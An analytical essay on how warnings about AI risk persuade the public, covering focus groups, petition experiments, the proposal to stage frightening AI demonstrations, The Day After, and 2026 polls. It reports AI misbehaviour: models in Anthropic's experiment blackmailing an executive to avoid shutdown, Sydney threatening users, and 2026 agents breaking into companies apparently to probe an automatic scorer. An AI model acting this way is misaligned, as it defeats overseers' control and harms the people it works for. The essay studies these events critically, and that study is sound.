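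The paper takes this as a sign that stories of harm to identifiable people create demand for rules, while warnings of extinction do not. The first half is plausible and fits the earlier finding that a story with an identifiable victim raises concern more than statistics do. But Google Trends, the tool behind the figures, doesn't report how many people searched. It scales every line to the highest point on the chart, so one large peak makes the other lines look flat. People who worry about extinction may also search for something else, such as the name of a book or a scientist they saw on television.

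The rise in searches for "AI regulation" could have had other causes. In late August 2025 there was also news that Super PACs, American political funds, planned to help elect opponents of AI regulation, and people who read it might have searched for the phrase. Even if the suicides caused the rise, a search only shows curiosity and, according to the paper, may not lead to lasting political activity.

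Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a campaign that starts with jobs and children and then pushes for general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These rules would also apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe. The paper compares this with the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a campaign about chatbots and children could lead only to an age limit for chatbots.

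Campaigners could also lose credibility. Someone who joins because she worries about her children using chatbots may feel misled if she later learns that the organisers mainly wanted to prevent extinction. The organisers would then face much the same suspicion as the AI companies.

All of Seismic's evidence predates the incidents of 2026, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In October 2025, a campaigner who warned about AI escaping human control had to rely mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests.

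### Replacing the executives with a real incident

Engagious happened to be testing messages when the details of the break-in came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a two-page summary of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage, then usually discuss it with a moderator. Engagious didn't name a client or publish the groups' sizes or scores.

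The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

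This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of suspect warnings, because a company is very unlikely to let its software attack another company for publicity. But Engagious didn't report why conservatives rejected the warnings. They may have suspected a sales pitch, disliked the men or found the claim far-fetched.

The evidence for the effect is weak, because the break-in wasn't the only thing that changed between the rounds:

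- In July the script claimed that AI was making people "dumber", which didn't convince participants who used AI themselves. In August it claimed that AI was "dehumanizing", which did much better, especially with liberals.
- The August script admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. A speaker who raises the listener's objection before she does may seem more honest, so this change could have made the catastrophe easier to believe too.
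- Engagious also compared two sets of groups without assigning people to them at random, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start.

Luck is even harder to rule out because focus groups are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 of 10 conservatives found the danger plausible in July and 7 of 10 did in August. If the script made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 18% of the time, even if participants answered independently, which people in a focus group don't.

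Engagious could separate the effects of the three script changes with a survey experiment. Including or omitting each change gives eight versions. If 500 people read each version, the survey would need 4,000 people, and researchers could test each change by comparing the 2,000 who saw it with the 2,000 who didn't.

Participants also heard only one side's account of the break-in. On 26 August, after the last group had taken part, the outside investigators reported that the agents had mostly been trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked. A sceptic could use that finding to dismiss the break-in as an expensive software fault, while others could be more disturbed that such a trivial aim led to an attack. Nobody has tested how well the story persuades people who have also heard a rebuttal.

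Engagious and Seismic agree more than their headlines suggest. Engagious's script also began with jobs, data centres and children, and only then turned to catastrophe. Engagious had expected this order to work, but didn't compare it with a script that began with extinction. It found that people who have heard about nearer harms and a real incident can find a catastrophe plausible, which is compatible with Seismic's finding that a single sentence about extinction does badly against one about jobs.

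### Rules that people support without the fear

Catastrophe may not need to be plausible for people to want rules. In July, when conservatives found the warnings unconvincing, Engagious's participants still supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- companies have to report worrying incidents
- companies have to keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
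- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips
- states may pass their own AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger sample. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Verasight's poll, which found large majorities for independent testing, was taken the same month.

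Conservatives accepted these rules grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" More alarm is unlikely to settle these doubts about whether the rules would work.

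Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, which did poorly. Participants didn't believe its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This fits Amodei's view that people find such promises deceptive. But Engagious was looking for arguments in favour of guardrails, and real opponents would probably drop their weakest claims after a first round of testing, as Engagious dropped "dumber".

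If people already support the rules, alarming messages can't add much support. Alarm could still make people care more or get them to act, but Engagious didn't measure either effect.

### Did alarm about jobs produce signatures?

An experiment by economists and political scientists came closer to measuring action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wanted to know why politicians talk so little about AI when voters worry about it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They preregistered the study and declared no competing interests.

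They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three short speeches by an invented politician about automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted that jobs and wages would fall and that the benefits would be concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

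Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, with one to protect workers, one to promote AI and one to do both. At the end of the survey, people who had chosen a petition could click through and sign it.

Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The next table shows how much each speech raised or lowered these figures, in percentage points.

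| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech made people more likely to want intervention but had no clear effect on their willingness to sign. The 95% interval for the effect on signing was about −1.7 to +3.3 points, so a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

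The balanced speech moved opinion and willingness to act in opposite directions, so a campaigner who asked only about opinions would have called it a success. Across the three countries, it mainly made people less willing to sign the petition to promote AI, which wouldn't worry a campaigner for tougher rules. But in the United States it also cut willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 4.4 points.

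Warnings about job losses may have had so little effect because most people were already worried. Before reading anything, about two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The rise in concern about job losses came mostly from people who had started out optimistic. Similarly, in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, worried comments had little effect on people who were already sceptical.

Older people were an exception. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign any petition by 6.7 points, and to sign the one protecting workers by 7.7 points. It had a similar effect on people not in work, education or training, many of whom are probably retired people from the same age group. Blue-collar workers were no more willing to sign after reading it. Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some differences will be due to chance, but the 7.7-point rise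 is about four times its standard error. Seismic's jobs messages also did best with over-65s. Fear for one's own job therefore seems a poor explanation for why people respond to warnings about jobs.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only 320 people, or 3%, did. That is roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Some of the rest may have lost interest because the link came at the end of the survey. The polling company had not allowed the researchers to put it right after the question. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful with Seismic's results, which also rest on what people said in a survey.

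People signed on a different website, so the researchers could not match the real signatures to the speeches. The experiment shows that the pessimistic speech didn't make more people say they would sign, but it can't show whether the speech got more people to sign.

Its effect on opinions didn't last either. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, in December 2024 and January 2025, and found no remaining differences between the groups in the policies they wanted. About half of the participants said they had become politically active on the subject or would, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

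The experiment has limits as a test of campaigning. The speeches came from a politician, whom people may distrust more than a campaigner. The petition to protect workers asked for "a fair and just transition", a much vaguer demand than a kill switch or a reporting rule, which gave people little reason to think that signing would achieve anything. The researchers tested only alarm about jobs, which might still produce more action than alarm about extinction. They collected their answers in 2024, and people may now find it easier to imagine losing their jobs to AI.

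People do organise when they have something nearby to stop. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, over 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, more than twice as many as at the start of 2026. Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate, ran for local office in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, opposing a $165 billion project. The groups mostly object to the water and electricity the buildings would use and to the profits going elsewhere, so their growth is little evidence that people have become more afraid of AI itself. But residents can find out which officials will decide on a data centre and vote against them.

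## The proposal to raise concern with frightening demonstrations

In Engagious's focus groups, people found a real break-in easier to believe than chief executives' warnings. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe similarly think the public and its leaders need to see what a dangerous AI system can do. A few would go further and stage a harmless demonstration rather than wait for an accident.

### What the proposal asks for

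*Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, compares two international plans. Governments would either ban work on more powerful AI or let it continue slowly under supervision. Both plans start by moving the world's AI chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. Raemon doubts that governments would take such an expensive step unless their leaders took AI much more seriously, and expects demonstrations to help, because "Sufficiently Scary Demos" could make the threat vivid to politicians who may not follow abstract arguments.

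In the discussion below the post, one comment sets out what such a demonstration would have to do:

- **Threaten leaders of several countries at once**, in a way that each of them would feel personally.
- **Stay legal.** It should resemble a very good prank, not an act that hurts someone.
- **Depend as little as possible on general intelligence.** The AI should have one extremely powerful, narrow skill, and just enough ability to act on its own that leaders don't see it as an ordinary weapon to keep under control.

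The comment doesn't give an example, so this one is invented. Five heads of government let researchers copy their phones and office networks. Within an hour, an AI agent reads the copied messages, imitates each leader's voice and uses it to send a military order to a sealed mailbox. Each leader hears the order in his or her own voice, and nobody is hurt.

The example also shows how the conditions conflict. Leaders who gave permission would expect something to happen, and a suspicious one would wonder how much the researchers had prepared. Without permission, the display would be more shocking, but the researchers would have broken into five governments. The display could also be too impressive, because a leader who sees a machine imitate a rival's voice may want such a machine.

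Supporters disagree about who should produce the demonstrations. One plan is for a careful company to race ahead of its competitors and then spend its lead on frightening displays. Raemon dislikes the racing, and mainly wants campaigners to have treaty proposals ready for the alarming displays that will come anyway. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, another forum post, recommends being ready to use the next public scare without becoming fear-mongers. Being ready costs little even if few scares change anything. Building a dangerous capability in order to show it off is much harder to justify, and needs all four of these premises:

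1. Abstract warnings fail.
2. People will read a vivid display as evidence of a larger danger.
3. That reading will lead them to act sensibly.
4. The display itself will do little harm.

### Do people need to see the danger?

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, supports the premise that abstract warnings fail. By October 1957, most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile, but few were alarmed. Then the satellite passed overhead, and people worried that the next one might carry a nuclear warhead. They had already known most of the relevant facts but hadn't thought about what they meant.

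A demonstration can also answer an objection that an argument can't. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the audience at some of its briefings a simple cipher to solve. They then watch an AI model write out its guesses and crack the cipher, usually much faster than they could. A staff member says that people who had insisted AI can't really think stop raising the objection. An earlier version used a graduate-level maths problem, which didn't impress people because they couldn't follow it. This is Palisade's own impression of its audiences, and the staff member suspects that many would still say AI can't be creative. The cipher rarely frightens anyone, so surprise may explain its effect better than fear does.

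Abstract warnings sometimes work, though. At the Harvard talk, newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the risk by 12 points on average after an hour of mostly argument. *Warning Shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the larger example of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians took the danger seriously because they saw a threat to themselves, and that they will take AI just as seriously once they understand that it could kill them too.

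The nuclear example is less reassuring than it looks, because the American government responded to the physicists' warning by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament but never agreed on the details.

So arguments can convince people who sit through them. Most people never do, and a demonstration's main advantage may be that it reaches them.

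### Will they read it as a sign of something worse?

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the second premise is the weakest. In Gwern's view, a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, not something they can simply observe. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry about AI when there is a warning shot is therefore only promising to worry once something convinces them.

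Gwern expects early failures to look clumsy and even sweet, like a small child threatening to kill his parents. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has the same assurance about AI. People have also drawn opposite lessons from the near misses of the Cold War. Some take them as proof of how close the world came to nuclear war, while others point out that no city was hit by a nuclear weapon and conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

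Near misses are ambiguous. When an airliner loses an engine and lands safely, the flight shows both that engines fail and that airliners can fly without one. A fault that engineers fix is more reassuring, even if the fix only stops the symptom.

A campaigner could avoid the circle that Gwern describes by asking people beforehand what would change their minds. One suggestion on LessWrong is to show officials the plan for a demonstration and get them to agree that something has to be done if it works. They might still go back on their word, but they would have to explain why.

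Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has tried something similar with people who disagreed about the risk. The sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They would raise it to only 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage.

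Raising an estimate from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by ten, though it can look like stubbornness. If the same evidence multiplied the odds by ten for someone who started at 20%, her estimate would rise to 71%. The two people might not find the evidence equally convincing, but the arithmetic shows why a demonstration may convert people who are half persuaded and hardly affect firm sceptics.

A demonstration also has to address the reason for someone's doubt:

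| What the sceptic believes | Could a demonstration change this belief? |
|---|---|
| AI will not become that capable for a very long time | Yes, by showing a capability the sceptic thought impossible |
| A highly intelligent AI would be kind | Partly, though the sceptic can say that the model on show wasn't intelligent enough |
| People would keep control of it, or would never be foolish enough to switch it on | Hardly, short of an actual disaster |

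The founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause development of more powerful AI, thinks an event can serve as a warning only if people already understand enough to interpret it. She imagines an AI system running hospital equipment that decides some intensive-care patients are better off dead and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. Rumours of murder spread. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. She contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew why many linguists thought a machine would need built-in rules of grammar to talk like a person, so when ChatGPT managed without them, she understood at once what that meant and changed career.

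A staged demonstration would avoid much of the confusion in her hospital story, because the organisers could explain the cause on the spot. But the audience would still need preparation. If people must already understand the danger to interpret the demonstration correctly, campaigners still have to do most of the persuading it was meant to spare them.

### Will they act sensibly?

Sputnik frightened Americans into a race. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. That response made sense for anyone who wanted the United States to catch up. Campaigners for a pause want to avoid a race, but a display of powerful AI could easily persuade a government that it has to build such a system first.

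Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book that Soares presented at Harvard, also doubt that shocks make people wise. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss the COVID pandemic. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Many also thought that a leak might have caused the pandemic. Yet in August 2025 such research was continuing with few restrictions around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the AI companies would say they needed to hurry and build better defences.

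People may also blame the wrong thing. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant led to much better safety standards, and supporters of frightening demonstrations treat this as a model for AI. Others say that the public blamed nuclear power in general, when the fault lay with a Soviet reactor design and how the staff ran it. That outcome would please someone who wants to stop a whole technology, but someone who wants precise rules would see how little control anyone has over the lesson the public learns.

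The best reply is that a shock tends to benefit whoever has a proposal ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some American officials already wanted to invade, and used the attacks to make it happen. Raemon advises drafting treaties now for the same reason. But AI companies and military planners can prepare proposals too, and they have more staff to do it.

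### Eight conditions for an effective warning

Researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have published a list of conditions that an incident must meet to bring about effective action:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to count on |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel it |
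| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment, before people get used to it |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further development instead of making them want more AI |
| Available response | Somebody has a workable policy ready, and people to argue for it |

They judged pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure against these conditions, and concluded that there may never be a warning that leads to the right response. Their discussion of infrastructure helps to explain what "visceral" means. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity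 to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was technically more sophisticated, but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

A staged demonstration should meet several conditions better than an accident would, because the organisers choose the date and can show that AI was responsible. They have less control over the other conditions. It is hard to surprise people with a demonstration announced in advance, and the audience may not want less AI after watching it.

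The three cases below are an accident, a laboratory experiment and a film. They are the closest things to a test of the proposal, but none was the kind of demonstration that the LessWrong comment describes.

### Sydney, a chatbot that made threats

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting some members of the public use a chatbot built into Bing, its search engine. In long conversations the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, became erratic. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. It threatened to report other people to the police or kill them.

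The strange behaviour fascinated the press. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* also reports that some people who had doubted the larger risks of AI seemed to take them more seriously afterwards, but this is one observer's impression. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which stopped most of the behaviour, and later relaxed the limit.

Gwern thinks the response to Sydney destroyed its value as a warning. Mikhail Parakhin, then a senior manager at Microsoft, treated the behaviour as a bug the company could easily patch. Others made jokes and songs about it, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". The threats were funny because people knew that a search engine's chatbot couldn't carry them out. According to Gwern, the patches didn't fix the underlying problems, and people who had seen Sydney would shrug at the next chatbot that made threats.

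Sydney meets most of the conditions. The behaviour was vivid, sudden, surprising and clearly caused by an AI system. It produced little backlash, and nobody had a policy ready. An open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared about five weeks later, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, so it's hard to tell how much Sydney contributed to the letter. No government or company agreed to the pause.

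Sydney is therefore some evidence that a strange display can get attention, but much weaker evidence that attention leads to action. A better-prepared campaign might have made more of the episode, but it could hardly have overcome the main obstacle, which was that Sydney was harmless. Displays that are safe enough to stage will usually have the same problem.

### Blackmail at an invented company

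In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that looks much more sinister. Its researchers gave 16 leading AI models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of the runs.

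Anthropic openly explained that the researchers had deliberately left the models few options besides failing or doing harm, and that it knew of no such case in real use. Claude behaved worse when it stated that it believed the situation was real than when it stated that it was probably in a test. That is some evidence that it wasn't just playing a part, although a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

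Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's reaction to laboratory results of this kind as a "collective shrug". They think the contrived set-up is part of the reason, because a viewer can say that the model was playing a role or that it misbehaved only some of the time. They also expect people to get used to such results, so that if a model tries a little harder to escape next year, it will seem like old news.

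The word "shrug" describes governments' response to the blackmail experiment better than readers'. The Doomsday packet, which included an article on the experiment, lowered readers' confidence in safety testing, though the other articles may account for much of that change. But it is hard to name a law or a pause that resulted from the experiment.

Knowledgeable people can also dismiss such results as obvious. Someone who understands how the models work can read the instructions and point out that the researchers gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to use. If nothing surprised him, he sees no reason to change his mind. One reply is that he should have predicted the 96% before he saw it. The cause here is so clear that a sceptic can blame the researchers, whereas in the founder's hospital story nobody could tell what had caused the harm.

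Anthropic sells the model it tested, so people may also suspect that making the model look dangerous helps sell it. The finding that competitors' models also resorted to blackmail eases that suspicion only a little.

### The night television showed a nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on people around Lawrence, Kansas. The film offered its characters no rescue. Anti-nuclear groups had promoted it as a $7 million advertisement for their cause, according to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. Before the broadcast, an actor warned parents on screen to keep young children away, and psychologists warned that viewers would feel depressed and helpless.

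Few other methods could have shown frightening images to as many people as the film did. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the television audience at that hour. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) compares this with a population of 234 million and adds that nearly every American had heard about the film.

Researchers ran random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast that evening. They also counted messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. *Before and After The Day After* reports that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or defence, or create a new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, who was building up the American arsenal. People often support their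 leader in a crisis, and the film may have felt like one. ABC also broadcast a discussion straight afterwards, where Reagan's secretary of state defended the government's policy.

The surveys don't rule out every effect. The film had received so much publicity that some people may have changed their minds before the first interview, in which case comparing the two surveys would miss it. Other researchers looked at different outcomes:

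- Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how salient nuclear war was and whether people thought that their own political actions could help to prevent it. They contrasted their findings with the impression that opinion polls had given.
- A study of students found that those who watched felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while 316 who had not watched became more favourable to nuclear warfare. The students decided for themselves whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study's own report admitted that most similar research had not found this pattern, though it cited early data from Schofield and Pavelchak in support.

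The film may therefore have affected how some people felt about nuclear war, but there is little sign that it changed what Americans wanted their government to do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as a success with the public, but these surveys are mostly evidence against that.

The case that the film had a large effect rests on Reagan's reaction to it. He saw it before the public did, after ABC's lawyers sent a copy to the White House, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. David Craig, a former television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, wrote a book with the subtitle *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. In GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), he argues that a drama could reach far more people than news programmes about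 the arms race.

But Reagan did not change course at once. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) notes that his government still deployed Pershing missiles in Europe after the broadcast, and that a series of real crises had shaken the government that autumn. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the treaty with Reagan, did not come to power until 1985. The film may have strengthened Reagan's dislike of nuclear war, but nobody can measure how much.

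If it did, the film supports the part of the LessWrong proposal that concerns leaders, since frightening one president could achieve more than frightening millions of viewers. It gives little support to the hope of waking up the public. The film was visceral and sudden, but it was hardly unexpected, because viewers already knew what nuclear weapons do. It may also have been less effective because it gave its characters no hope, as Witte's model of fear appeals would predict.

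Few people have such a clear picture of an AI catastrophe, so a good film about one might teach them more. In the discussion of *Warning Shots*, one commenter argues that a warning has to be visceral but needn't be real, and recommends written scenarios, video games and films such as *Slaughterbots*, which shows swarms of small killer drones. Fiction is cheap, legal and safe. But a film can't show that the events in it are possible, and a science-fiction film is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks dangerous AI is science fiction.

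### The ethics of deliberate alarm

Some people who worry about AI say privately that they hope for a warning shot. The founder of PauseAI US finds this callous, since she is trying to prevent such a disaster. *Warning Shots* asks readers to imagine telling the public that campaigners knew of the danger and let people die because they thought everyone else was too stupid to understand.

Thinking that a small disaster might prevent a larger one is wrong only when it affects what someone does. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in a hospital's AI system and keeps quiet because an accident would help her campaign about AI risk. She has put strangers in danger without asking them. The best moral argument for staged demonstrations is that if a harmless display could teach the same lesson, nobody would have a reason to hope for a harmful accident.

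The demonstration has to be harmless, and the fourth premise assumes that it will be. But Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a safety test, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into real companies in 2026 were supposed to be in closed test environments. A demonstration designed to threaten several heads of state would need a more dangerous system than most tests do, and its organisers would be under pressure to make it impressive.

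Publicity can also spread the capability. A public demonstration that an AI system can design a dangerous virus shows terrorists that it is worth trying, even if the organisers keep the method secret. Hacking demonstrations are easier to handle because the organisers can warn the software's owners and wait for a fix before going public. A private briefing would reduce the risk in both cases and suit a proposal aimed at leaders.

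Frightening stories about AI can influence AI models, because developers train them on text from the internet. That text now includes thousands of accounts of Sydney. Gwern reports that later models, especially one that Meta released in 2024, could imitate Sydney's manner, and expects the same of any future model trained on these accounts. A widely reported demonstration of an AI system that lies and escapes would add similar text.

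An accurate demonstration can still mislead because of how researchers chose the experiment. A critic has accused Palisade Research of changing an experiment until the result looks scary and then publishing it. A staff member admitted that the group used to be closer to this, but said that it now looks for results that matter to its argument about AI escaping control and would publish results that weakened its case.

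An invented example shows how much. Suppose a safe model does something alarming in 5% of scenarios and a dangerous one in 30%. If researchers choose a single scenario and the model misbehaves, the result is six times as likely with the dangerous model. A viewer who thought that there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should now put it at 60%. If the researchers try 20 scenarios and show only one that worked, they will find something to show with the safe model too, with a probability of

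1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The dangerous model is almost certain to produce the result, so the result is only about 1.6 times as likely as with a model that isn't dangerous. The viewer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous should rise to just 28%. A demonstrator who reveals how many scenarios failed therefore gives the audience information it needs, as does a researcher who registers a prediction in advance.

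A weak or rigged demonstration would damage the credibility of people who warn about AI. One commenter on LessWrong thinks they can raise the alarm only a limited number of times, and will end up like the boy who cried wolf if they do it over weak claims. Roniger's readers found the most frightening article the least credible. If a famous demonstration turned out to be rigged, sceptics would bring it up in response to every later warning, including the accurate ones.

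A demonstration could avoid most of these problems if its organisers agreed the test with sceptics beforehand, let an independent laboratory run it and promised to publish the result either way. The sceptics would have to say what they would do if the model behaved dangerously, which would answer Gwern's complaint about conclusions. The organisers would have to accept that the model might behave well in front of their audience.

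## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the public response

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by the heads of leading AI companies. No developer paused training as the letter asked, and the statement proposed no specific measures. Neither held the public's attention for long. Searches for "AI extinction" soon fell back, and politicians were still saying little about AI in late 2024.

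In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations, which gave campaigners alarming examples they didn't have to stage. By September the leaders of both companies were calling for a slower pace.

### Who asked for a slowdown, and who refused

Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown first, in a summer letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they move, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI, an Indian news agency, Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

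The companies adopted the one step out of three that need not slow them down. An evaluator inside a company can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company can still train the next one. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

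Some warnings were much blunter than Amodei's. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Supporters of federal action ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

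The 2026 calls for a slowdown reached far more people than most warnings do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about the calls. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for a warning about AI.

### What the polls found, from March to November

Public opinion of AI had worsened before most of these events. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, taken on 19–23 March with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In the poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the real rise was between about 6 and 16 points. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion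 fell from 18% to 11%, so most of the increase in pessimism seems to have come from people who had been undecided.

The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose even more, from 56% to 70%. Only 30% of those in work were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. Quinnipiac's interviewers finished two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost four months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

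The next large survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, questioned 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August, during the summer's events. The volunteers were recruited to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Half were worried about AI, and 30% were angry, up from 19% in late 2024. OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until 20 July, so many people answered before they could have heard who was responsible. The rise in anger also took place over more than a year and a half, so it is hard to attribute to any one event.

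People grew angrier while using AI more. The share who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Familiarity evidently doesn't remove the worry, since 48% of daily users said they were worried, about the same share as among other people.

Average confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If frightening news had been the main influence, both groups should have become less confident. Many people may instead have been reacting to Trump, who had tied himself to the industry. The reversal did not extend to policy, where 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

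Three national polls followed in September, all after Amodei's essay or close to it:

- **Reuters/Ipsos** questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing down AI development would be a good thing according to 55% and a bad thing according to 13%, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, compared with 36% in August.
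- **CBS News** published its poll on 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.
- **AP-NORC**, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. It drew them from a panel recruited at random, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought development was too slow.

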